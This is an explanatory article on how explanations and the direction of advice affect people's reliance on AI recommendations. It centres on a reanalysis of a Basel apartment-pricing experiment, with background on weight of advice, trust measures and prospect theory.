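# How the framing of a decision affects reliance on AI advice, compared with explanations

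## Reliance, explanations and framing: the basic ideas

Reliance on AI advice is the behaviour of letting an AI system's recommendation change or settle one's decision. Suppose a person plans to sublet an apartment for $1,000 a month, then settles on $870 after an AI pricing system recommends $830. The advice evidently lowered the price by $130, but the person did not follow it fully. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" forms a view, receives advice and makes the final decision. They first studied it with human advisers. Experiments with AI advisers multiplied from about 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

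Many researchers have studied whether explanations determine how far a person moves toward an AI's advice, on the theory that people will use advice better if they can see the reasons for it. Another possibility is that the move depends mostly on the decision itself, for example on whether the AI recommends a higher or a lower price. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), an online experiment in which 380 people priced apartments, reported that the direction of the recommended change mattered more than the explanation. Judging that result requires a measure of reliance and clear definitions of "trust", "explanation" and "framing", which researchers use in different ways.

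### Measuring how far a person moves

The usual measure for numerical decisions is the weight of advice. It compares the distance the person moved with the distance the person would have had to move to adopt the recommendation in full:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (recommendation − initial estimate)

The initial estimate is the judgement the person gives before seeing the recommendation. In the apartment case, the weight is (870 − 1,000) / (830 − 1,000) ≈ 0.76, so the person moved about three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. A final price of $1,000 would give a weight of 0, the midpoint of $915 would give 0.5, and $830 would give 1. A negative weight means that the person moved away from the recommendation. For example, someone who reacted to the $830 by asking $1,050 would score −0.29. The weight can also exceed 1 if the person goes past the recommendation,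 in this case to a price below $830.

The minus signs cancel, so the measure works the same way upwards and downwards. If the AI had recommended $1,170 and the person had gone up to $1,130, the weight would again be 0.76. A researcher can therefore test whether people follow advice to raise a number as closely as advice to lower it.

The ratio can be extreme or undefined when the recommendation is close or equal to the initial estimate. A person who starts at $1,000, receives a recommendation of $990 and then asks $970 scores 3. If the recommendation equals the initial estimate, the denominator is zero, so there is no score. Researchers therefore discard or trim some of their data, in different ways. The apartment experiment dropped participants with weights of −1 or lower, or 2 or higher. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which had people revise forecasts, left out cases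 where the advice and initial forecast were less than five units apart. It then set remaining values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Its averages were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Setting negative values to 0 gives a person who moved away from the advice the same score as one who ignored it.

Groups can also have the same average weight even though their members use advice in very different ways. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone settles halfway between their own estimate and the recommendation, or from one in which half adopt the recommendation and half ignore it.

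For decisions without a scale, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, researchers use the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people drop their own answer for the AI's. Like the weight of advice, it requires a first answer given without help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collect such an answer. Outside the laboratory, people often see the recommendation before they have formed any view, so researchers can't measure how far they moved towards it.

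### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), argue that asking people whether they trust a system does not measure whether they rely on it. They use a definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation where one is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. In a common one, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". Reliance is what people do with the advice, and an observer can record it without asking them anything.

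Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice after concluding that it is still the best option. A client can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Workload, self-confidence and the risk attached to the task also affect whether people follow advice.

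People's trust in an AI only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and their tendency to follow the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report a starker case. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chat assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, they still ended up with the assistant's answer 61% of the time. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, this group gave an average of 2.5 out of 7. Some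 switching would be expected by chance, since the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about from the start. The researchers put that chance rate at about 40% on average, and the excess over it was still statistically clear. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that these students were mostly no longer following the assistant's advice.

Part of the trouble is that researchers usually give the questionnaire once, at the end, and ask about the system as a whole, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who collect only ratings may wrongly conclude that people will or will not rely on a system, and that those who record only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. They suspect that this confusion explains some of the contradictory findings on transparency, which means giving people information about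 how an AI system works or why it produced an output. One experiment on fake hotel reviews counted how often people followed the AI, called the result trust, and found that explanations raised it. Another, on university admissions, used a rating scale and found no effect. These findings may not conflict, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second collected ratings.

### When reliance is appropriate

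People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong, so more reliance is not necessarily better. Judging whether reliance is appropriate therefore requires knowing the correct answer. Suppose a patient has influenza, and a person must tell influenza from dengue fever with an AI's help, much as participants did in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). If the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

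| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue (wrong) | Influenza (right) | Influenza | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Dengue (wrong) | Influenza (right) | Dengue | Under-reliance |
| Influenza (right) | Dengue (wrong) | Influenza | Correct self-reliance |
| Influenza (right) | Dengue (wrong) | Dengue | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues, who developed this scheme, exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If both choose influenza and the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used an older method, which counts it as over-reliance when a person who was wrong alone receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. Because the newer method excludes this case, two experiments can report different rates of over-reliance even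 if their participants behaved the same way.

The scheme yields two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times a person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

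Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance need to be read together. When Schemmer and colleagues had 100 people judge hotel reviews with unexplained AI advice, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. Participants therefore abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, about as often as they switched to right advice. We would expect this if people were reluctant to change their minds and could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

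The weight of advice doesn't take the correct answer into account, so it can't show whether a person was right to move toward the advice. The person who moved from $1,000 to $870 scores 0.76 whatever the best price for the apartment was. If it was $850, the move cut the error from $150 to $20. If it was $1,000, the move created an error of $130. If it was $870, then 0.76 was the ideal weight, and both ignoring the AI and following it completely would have been mistakes. The apartment experiment had no correct price, and the researchers generated each recommendation by adding or subtracting a random 10 to 20% of the participant's own figure. Its results can therefore show that people relied more under one condition than another, but not that they relied better.

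Judging case by case whether to follow an AI's advice improves accuracy only when a person can recognise some of the AI's errors. If the errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate.

### Two kinds of explanation

Researchers hope that explanations will, among other things, make errors recognisable. The kinds that matter most for the apartment question are post-hoc explanations. These are sentences or displays, produced after the AI has reached its output, that give reasons for the output without showing the computation itself.

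A feature-importance explanation states which inputs mattered most to the output. For the apartment, it might read, "The recommended price is $830 because the apartment has one bedroom and is 1.8 miles from public transit." A counterfactual explanation states how the output would have changed if certain inputs had been different, for example, "If the apartment were 0.3 miles from public transit, the recommended price would be $960."

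Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations both draw partly on social scientists' accounts of how people explain things to each other. People usually select a few reasons rather than give a complete causal history. They also usually have a contrast in mind, so someone who asks "why $830?" tends to mean "why $830 and not the $1,000 I expected?". Both forms of explanation are selective, but counterfactuals are also contrastive, which is why *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* predicted that they would have the stronger effect.

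The example shows why people hope explanations will help. If the person knows that a new station has opened around the corner, the explanation shows them that the system is using an old distance, so they have good reason to disregard the $830. If they had not thought about transit at all, the explanation brings it to their attention, and it is sensible to lower the price. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance in the first case and under-reliance in the second.

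Explanations may also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, because a person who cannot check the reasons may take their mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Schemmer and colleagues thought explanations could plausibly either help or harm people's ability to resist wrong advice, so they declined to predict which would happen.

Researchers have also hoped, more simply, that people will accept more advice when it comes with reasons. The apartment experiment tested the hypotheses that explanations would raise reliance and trust. Designers may want explanations to make people use a system more or to make them use it more wisely, and they should judge success differently for each goal.

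### Four things that go by the name of framing

The term "framing" can be traced fairly exactly to Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose the certain option. A separate group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although a consistent chooser ought to make the same choice under either description.

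Research on advice repeatedly uses two further ideas from the same work. A reference point is the outcome from which a person measures gains and losses. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so a person is more upset by losing $100 than pleased by winning $100.

Research on AI advice uses "framing", or a similar term, for at least four different manipulations. The closest to the original meaning is describing payoffs as gains or losses. *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance* paid some participants for good performance and deducted money from others' starting endowment for poor performance. Participants who earned money preferred a human assistant to an AI even after seeing that the AI did better. This preference disappeared among those who stood to lose money. If the final sums are the same under both schemes, this is framing in the strict sense. However,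 the study measured whom people chose to delegate the task to, which is not quite the same as whether they revise their own estimates.

Researchers also vary how they describe the adviser. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) varied how they presented an algorithm to almost 1,500 people estimating prices, and how they paid them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that reliance fell by 20.1% on average when people first saw a description of the AI's values. Whether this is framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense depends on what the description contains. Calling the same program an "algorithm" or an "expert system" may give people no new information, but describing its values or how often it is right gives them information they have good reason to use.

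The wording of the advice raises the same difficulty. "The right price is $830" and "I am not sure, but perhaps around $830" contain the same number, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier evidence that expressions of uncertainty in a language model's output can change how much people rely on it. A person who gives the hedged version less weight is responding to evidence if the hedge reflects how reliable the number is, but to style if the system hedges at random.

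The direction of the recommended change, which stood out in the apartment experiment, is not framing in the strict sense. Recommendations of $830 and $1,170 are different options rather than two descriptions of one, because the two rents bring different incomes and different chances of finding a tenant. A person can consistently accept the lower figure and refuse the higher one, perhaps because they suspect that $1,000 was already on the high side. The students in the disease problem could not defend their choices this way, because both versions of the problem described the same options. A difference in how people respond to advice to raise and advice to lower is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bias.

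Direction can still affect which frame a person adopts. Someone who has just written down $1,000 may take it as the reference point, and then $830 looks like a loss of $170 a month. But the same person may already think of the apartment as let. The loss to fear is then an empty apartment, which advice to ask for more makes more likely. Loss aversion would make people resist advice to lower the price in the first case and advice to raise it in the second, so we can't use it to predict which direction they will resist unless we know their reference point.

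## An experiment on apartment prices: direction of advice against explanation

Nicolas Scharowski and four colleagues at the University of Basel ran the apartment experiment and published it in 2023 as *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*. All six of their hypotheses were about explanations. They also varied the direction of the recommended change because they suspected from earlier work on cognitive bias that it might matter, and its effect became their main result.

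The paper's figures don't quite support its conclusion that the direction of the advice influenced reliance more than the explanations did. People who received no explanation followed advice to raise a price as closely as advice to lower it. Only people who received explanations followed one more closely than the other, so it is hard to say that either factor mattered more.

### The task

The researchers took the property setting from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), an earlier set of experiments on how people use a statistical model's predictions. In the first two of those experiments, people were no more likely to follow a clear model with a few inputs than an opaque one with many.

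In the Basel version, participants imagined subletting six apartments through a website. The apartments were real listings from the property site Zillow, two small, two medium and two large, each with a list of features such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to public transit. For each one, participants entered an initial estimate, saw a price recommended by the website's AI, and then set a final price. The researchers told them that a lower price would make it easier to find a tenant but bring less profit. The AI's stated goal was a price that would find a tenant at a reasonable profit.

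The recommendations came from a simple program, not an AI. It set each one a random 10 to 20% above or below the participant's own estimate, advising every participant to raise the price of three randomly chosen apartments and lower the price of the other three. To make the AI seem real, the researchers asked participants which state they lived in, claimed that the AI used data from that state's capital, and displayed the recommendation as if it were the output of a computer console. Participants seem to have believed this, as their average certainty that the AI could recommend an accurate price rose slightly over the session, to 7.59 on a ten-point scale.

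The control group saw only the recommended price. A second group also saw a feature-importance explanation, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation, which gave the same reasons and added a contrast. Because the program chose the direction of the advice at random, the researchers used different explanations for advice to raise and advice to lower.

Participants earned $1.50, and the researchers promised a further $0.30 to the 10% who made the best estimates. They meant the promise to create some uncertainty, because trust has little meaning without it. But there was no true price, so no estimate could be better than another, and everyone got the bonus.

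The researchers recruited 913 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 798 finished, and the analysis included 380. They were 37 years old on average, 61% were men, and 68% had a university degree.

### What the researchers found

The average weight of advice in each group was as follows.

| Group | Participants | Advice to raise | Advice to lower | Lower minus raise |
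|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 130 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Feature importance | 143 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual | 107 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The researchers report that people moved 0.69 of the way to a random number on average, although the group means imply about 0.71. Either figure is hard to compare with those from other experiments, because the result depends so much on how it is calculated. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for example, fitting a single weight to all the forecasts together gave the company AI a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.38.

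To separate the effects of direction and explanation, the Basel researchers used a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that gives each person their own baseline, so that someone who generally follows advice closely doesn't distort the comparison. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the article, gives the formula, which in words is:

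weight of advice = constant + one comparison between explanation groups + direction + the person's own baseline

The researchers fitted the model three times, once for each pair of explanation groups. Direction had a statistically significant coefficient of 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.07, p < 0.001). None of the differences between explanation groups was significant. The coefficients were 0.01 for feature importance against control (p = 0.53), 0.02 for counterfactual against control (p = 0.19) and 0.01 for counterfactual against feature importance (p = 0.53).

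The researchers then plotted the data and saw that the explanations seemed to increase reliance only when the AI advised a lower price. They split the data by direction of advice and refitted the model to each part. For advice to lower the price, the counterfactual group relied on the AI more than the control group did (coefficient 0.04, p = 0.02), but the feature-importance group did not differ significantly from the control group (0.02, p = 0.27). For advice to raise the price, the explanations had no effect. The researchers suggested loss aversion as the reason, since people advised to ask for more may have worried about being left with an empty apartment, whatever explanation they saw.

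Explanations did not significantly raise trust on the twelve-item questionnaire. The group averages, out of 7, were 5.01 for control, 4.95 for feature importance and 5.10 for counterfactual (p = 0.46). The researchers also scored the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately. The control group scored highest on both, at 5.11 for trust and 3.12 for distrust, but neither set of differences was significant.

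The questionnaire can detect some differences in trust. Scharowski reports a later study in which people watched videos of chatbots answering simple questions. The trust items averaged 4.53 for a chatbot that answered correctly and 1.78 for one that got basic facts wrong, such as whether a mouse is bigger than an elephant. Explaining a rent would presumably have a much smaller effect, which the apartment experiment could easily have missed. Since participants rated the AI only once, after advice in both directions, the experiment can't show whether direction affected their trust.

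### The gap between raising and lowering appears only with explanations

The researchers write that participants relied more on advice to lower their price estimates "regardless of providing explanations", but the control group's results contradict this. That group's mean and median weight of advice were both 0.69, whether the advice was to raise or lower the estimate. The gap between the two directions was 0.05 in the feature-importance group and 0.11 in the counterfactual group.

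The researchers' model had no interaction term, which would have let the effect of direction differ between groups. It estimated a single direction effect for everybody, which amounts to averaging the three groups' effects of 0, 5 and 11 points. Weighted by group size, the average is 5 points, which matches the coefficient they reported. The counterfactual group made up 28% of the sample but accounts for about 62% of that average, while the control group contributes nothing because its effect was 0.

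A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the interaction is probably not due to chance, at least for these apartments and these explanations. Judging from the t-value for direction, a person's weight of advice typically varied by about 0.33 from one apartment to the next. On that basis, the 11-point difference between the counterfactual group's gap and the control group's has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This gives a p-value of around 0.002, or about 0.01 at worst, allowing for rounding in the published means. The control group's gap is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way, so people without explanations may still have had a slight preference that the experiment did not detect.

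This pattern does not fit well with the idea that people simply resist advice to raise a price, because the control group should then have resisted it too.

A simpler possibility is that the reasons given for lowering a price were more convincing than the reasons given for raising it. Someone who has priced an apartment generously may be struck by a reminder that it is 1.8 miles from public transit, but learn nothing from a reminder that it has an elevator, which they had already counted. With only six apartments, a few persuasive sentences could produce much of an 11-point gap. The control group read no reasons, so it should show no gap if this account is right. The researchers could have tested this by having other people rate how persuasive each explanation was.

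### Direction and explanation in the same units

The claim that direction mattered more than explanation draws on a comparison of coefficients, which were 0.05 for direction and 0.01 and 0.02 for the explanations. These coefficients are probably not in the same units. The following table shows each one with the corresponding difference between group means.

| Comparison | Reported coefficient | Difference between means |
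|---|---|---|
| Lower against raise, everyone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Feature importance against control, all advice | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Counterfactual against control, all advice | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Counterfactual against feature importance, all advice | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Feature importance against control, advice to lower | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual against control, advice to lower | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The direction coefficient equals the difference in means, but each explanation coefficient is only about half the difference in means between the two groups it compares. This would happen if the researchers coded direction as 0 and 1 but coded the two explanation groups in each comparison as −1 and +1, a common way to set up a contrast. A regression coefficient gives the change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the predictor, and −1 to +1 is two units, so the difference between the explanation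 groups is twice the coefficient.

The researchers don't state the coding in the article, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. Their data and scripts, which are public on the Open Science Framework, should show whether it is right. Their discussion also supports it, because they write there that the counterfactual group relied "up to 9 percentage points more" on advice to lower than the control group did on advice to raise. The control group had the same mean for both directions, so this is in effect the same comparison for which they report about 4% in the results section. Scharowski repeats the 4% in the dissertation.

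Measured in the same units, direction made a difference of 5 points and counterfactual explanations 3.5 points, averaged over both directions. Direction still had the larger effect, but only by 1.5 points. Both effects are also small in dollars. If the AI recommended $830 to someone who started at $1,000, the average participant would come down by about $120. A 5-point difference would change that amount by $8.50, and a 3.5-point difference would change it by about $6.

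Even this ranking depends on how often the program advised raising or lowering. It did each equally often, so the 3.5-point explanation effect is the average of a 9-point effect for advice to lower and a slightly negative effect for advice to raise. If the program had advised lowering for five of the six apartments and people had behaved the same way, the average explanation effect would have been about 7 points. The direction effect would still have been 5 points, and the main finding would have been that explanations mattered more than direction.

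Comparing the groups directly also doesn't clearly show whether direction or explanation mattered more. Direction changed the weight of advice by 11 points among people who saw counterfactuals, and counterfactuals changed it by 9 points when the advice was to lower the price. But direction made no difference to people who saw no explanation, and explanations made almost no difference when the advice was to raise the price.

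The researchers also make the weaker claim that the effect of explanations "cannot be readily understood without considering" which way the advice points. This claim about an interaction holds up much better, and the group means support it. In practice, a company that adds counterfactual explanations to a pricing tool might test them only on advice to lower, find that they work, and wrongly expect the same result for advice to raise.

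### Precision, a late split and discarded participants

The experiment's design largely explains why direction was highly significant even though its effect was only slightly larger than that of counterfactuals. Every participant received advice in both directions, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so comparing explanations meant comparing different people, who vary a good deal in how readily they follow any advice.

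The reported t-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for direction and about 2.6 points for counterfactual explanations against control. A direction effect therefore needed to be only about 3 points to reach significance, while an explanation effect had to exceed 5. An explanation effect as large as the direction effect would probably have missed that threshold. Doubling the reported limits gives a confidence interval for the counterfactual effect of roughly −2 to 8 points. The interval for direction, 3 to 7 points, lies entirely inside it, so the experiment doesn't establish which average effect is larger.

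The researchers may also have overestimated how precisely they measured the effect of direction. Their model included differences between people in how much they follow advice in general, but not in how they respond to direction. If some people lean towards low prices and others towards high ones, the true standard error is larger than 1.4 points. The rough test of the interaction has the same weakness.

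The only significant result for explanations, for the counterfactual group (p = 0.02), came from a split that the researchers chose after seeing the pattern in a plot. They compared two explanation groups with the control group in each half of the data, which makes four tests. A standard correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the result would not pass. A significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't establish that the halves differ. A single model with an interaction term would have tested that difference directly, using all the data.

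Another concern is that the researchers excluded more than half of the people who finished. They dropped 36 for failing an attention check and 310 for a wrong answer to one of three questions about the survey. Excluding people who weren't reading is reasonable, because they can't respond to an explanation they haven't read, but some of the 310 may have been attentive. One question was whether they had been asked to price a house for sale to a company, which a hurried reader could confuse with the actual task of pricing an apartment for sublet on a website.

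The remaining 72 exclusions, of people with extreme weights of advice, are more troubling because they depended on the outcome. The researchers followed earlier studies in making these exclusions, and many of the values were probably typing errors or careless answers. But if an explanation irritated someone into moving sharply away from the advice, the researchers would also have excluded that person, and the explanation would have looked more effective than it was.

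The article reports the total number of exclusions but not the number in each group. The final groups were uneven, with 143 people in the feature-importance group and 107 in the counterfactual group. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each of the three groups, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 7% of the time, so the imbalance is only weak evidence that exclusion rates differed between groups. Rerunning the analysis with the 72 excluded people included and extreme values trimmed would show whether the exclusions affected the results.

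### What random advice can show

In a real market, a good pricing system would mostly advise people who had asked too much to lower their price and people who had asked too little to raise it. If the two groups responded differently, the cause could be either the direction of the advice or the kind of person who receives it. In the apartment experiment, the direction was random and the size of the recommended change did not depend on it, so the researchers could isolate the effect of direction. People in the control group, who were given no reasons, followed advice to lower and advice to raise equally closely.

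The method also held the quality of the advice constant, which matters because people rely less on systems they have seen make mistakes.

The drawback of this design was that the advice was random and contained no information, so the explanations could not help anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive the explanations were. When counterfactuals raised the weight of advice from 0.69 to 0.78, people were moving further towards a random number because it came with a reason. This was not clearly over-reliance, since participants had no way of knowing that the number was random, and following a website's price recommendation is usually sensible.

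The advice was also always plausible. It always differed from the person's own estimate, but never by more than 20%. The researchers suggest that explanations might matter more when a recommendation looks wrong, since people would then have more reason to read them. Participants also had little at stake. An empty apartment cost them nothing, and the promised bonus rewarded good estimates, so they had no obvious reason to prefer erring high or low. Someone letting their own apartment might respond differently to the direction of the advice.

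### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Two of the researchers, Scharowski and Klaus Opwis, later worked with von Felten and colleagues to study a different human bias, the neglect of how common each outcome is. The later evidence therefore comes from experiments that share only part of the design.

The direction of advice that people favour seems to depend on the task. *Crowd control* (2020) reports experiments in which people made an estimate, saw estimates from others, and then revised their own. They gave more weight to the others' estimates when these were higher than their own. Participants tended to guess too low, so this improved their accuracy. The experiments did not involve AI or rental income, but the result counts against a general preference for adjusting numbers downwards.

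The closest later test of explanations also used property prices. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) assigned 236 people to one of four groups: no explanation, feature importance, an ordinary counterfactual, or an "interval" counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single one. Participants first estimated house prices with the AI's help and learned the true price each time. Later, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it.

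Only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Feature importance and ordinary counterfactuals, the two kinds of explanation in the apartment experiment, made no significant difference. That fits the weak average effects in Basel, although Röber and colleagues did not find significant differences between the kinds of explanation.

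Their experiment can't test the interaction between explanation and direction of advice, because participants gave no initial estimate before seeing the AI's price. Also, every counterfactual described how the house would have to change for the AI to predict a price 50,000 lower.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the Basel researchers' broader view that what an AI recommends matters more than how it explains itself. In the study, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw a recommended portfolio, and could then revise their choices. Each participant was randomly assigned an aggressive or conservative recommendation, with or without a short rationale. Participants saw only one version, so both factors were measured by comparing different people, which removes one source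 of the imbalance in the Basel design.

People who saw the aggressive recommendation and people who saw the conservative one ended up with portfolios that differed by about 37% of the distance between the two recommendations. The rationale had no detectable effect. This shows that people act on the content of AI advice, with or without reasons. However, the 37% is closer to a weight of advice than to a direction effect, so it is comparable to the overall average of about 0.7 in the apartment experiment, not to the 5-point gap between lowering and raising. Choi and colleagues did not set out to test whether people follow advice to take more risk as closely as advice to take less.

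Their results also do not rule out an effect of explanations as large as the one in Basel. People carried over 41% of the difference to their final portfolios with a rationale and 32% without one. This gap of 9 points is the same size as the counterfactual effect on advice to lower a rent, but its standard error was between 6 and 7 points, so the experiment could not distinguish an effect of that size from zero even with 400 participants.

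## Why advice to raise and advice to lower may be treated differently

The Basel researchers suggested loss aversion to explain their result, but loss aversion can make people resist advice in either direction, depending on the reference point. People may instead follow a recommendation because departing from it and being wrong feels worse, or looks worse to others, than an ordinary mistake. Or an empty apartment may cost more than a low rent, which would make it sensible to take more care over raising a price than lowering it.

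### How prospect theory values gains and losses

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people count each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and they treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The textbook way to value such an option is instead to multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

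Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value of gaining or losing x dollars as:

value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent is below 1 because people become less sensitive to a change the further it is from the reference point. An extra $100 means more to someone who has gained $100 than to someone who has gained $1,000. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient.

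For probabilities, they used this formula:

weight of p = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a loss then counts as about 17%, and an 80% chance of a gain as about 61%.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices, although Tversky and Kahneman argued from other experiments that this makes little difference. The 2.25 is the median student's coefficient. Later researchers have disputed its size, so it's worth checking whether a conclusion would still hold with a smaller coefficient.

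The students' answers also depended heavily on the reference point. In one problem, they compared a coin toss between losing $20 and winning $50 with another in which they could lose $50. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, the median student wanted the possible win to be $62 larger, about twice the added loss. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the outcomes, so that nobody could lose money, the median student wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30.

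The theory does not specify which reference point a person will adopt. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a framing phase, in which the person forms a picture of the options, and a valuation phase, in which the formulas apply. They write that "no formal theory" is available for the framing phase.

### One apartment and three reference points

Suppose an apartment has a 90% chance of finding a tenant at $1,000, an 80% chance at $1,170 and a 97% chance at $830. The expected rents are $900, $936 and $805. An owner who cared only about expected rent would accept advice to raise the price from $1,000 to $1,170 and reject advice to lower it to $830.

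Now suppose the owner already thinks of the apartment as let at $1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and the exponent and the probability weights are left out:

- Keeping $1,000: 0.10 × (−1,000 × 2.25) = −225
- Raising to $1,170: 0.80 × 170 + 0.20 × (−1,000 × 2.25) = −314
- Lowering to $830: 0.97 × (−170 × 2.25) + 0.03 × (−1,000 × 2.25) = −439

Keeping the price is the least bad option, so this owner resists advice in both directions. The full formulas give the same order, with values of −167, −197 and −269. The owner would refuse to raise the price at any loss-aversion coefficient above 1.36, and would refuse to lower it even without loss aversion, because that would reduce the expected rent.

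The answer changes if the owner uses a different reference point. If the reference point is an empty apartment, any rent is a gain, so loss aversion does not apply. If the owner cares only about whether the apartment is let, an empty apartment is a loss and the difference between $830 and $1,170 does not matter.

| Reference point | Lower to $830 | Keep $1,000 | Raise to $1,170 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
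| Let at $1,000 | −439 | −225 | −314 | Keep |
| Empty | 805 | 900 | 936 | Raise |
| Let at any rent | −68 | −225 | −450 | Lower |

The preference for raising in the second row is fragile. With the full formulas, the three prices are within about 2% of each other, because people underweight high probabilities of a gain.

*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* treats the risk of an empty apartment as a loss, but not the drop from $1,000 to $830. This explanation fits the bottom row and is possible, since participants had no tenant and had only just typed in the $1,000. But the experiment did not measure or vary their reference point, and the other rows fit the instructions equally well.

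The bottom row also does not explain why the control group relied equally on both kinds of advice. The researchers suggest that explanations persuade people only where loss aversion is absent. For this to be true, loss aversion would have to be strong enough to cancel the effect of an explanation for raising the price, yet too weak to reduce reliance among people who saw no explanation. The researchers say the loss-aversion interpretation needs further investigation.

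### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

A recommendation could itself become the reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this idea. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, which is the safe option, or release them, which is the risky one. The model works as follows:

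1. A designer chooses a rule by which an algorithm recommends "safe" or "risky".
2. The judge sees the recommendation and also has private information, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.
3. The judge chooses. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost, A. Releasing someone who commits a crime or misses their court date has a cost, B.
4. If the judge departed from the recommendation and was wrong, the mistake feels worse than A or B alone. Departing and being right carries no penalty.

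Without the penalty in the last step, the judge should release the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most A / (A + B). If B is three times A, the limit is 25%.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that prospect theory produces this kind of penalty if the judge compares each result with what following the recommendation would have brought. The judge then gives more weight to a mistake made against the recommendation, by a factor equal to the loss-aversion coefficient. With a coefficient of 2.25, a judge who would otherwise release defendants with a risk of up to 25% would accept a risk of up to 43% if the algorithm recommended release, but only up to 13% if it recommended jail. Both figures assume that the judge's estimate of the risk already reflects the recommendation, so the shift comes only from the wish to avoid mistakes made against advice.

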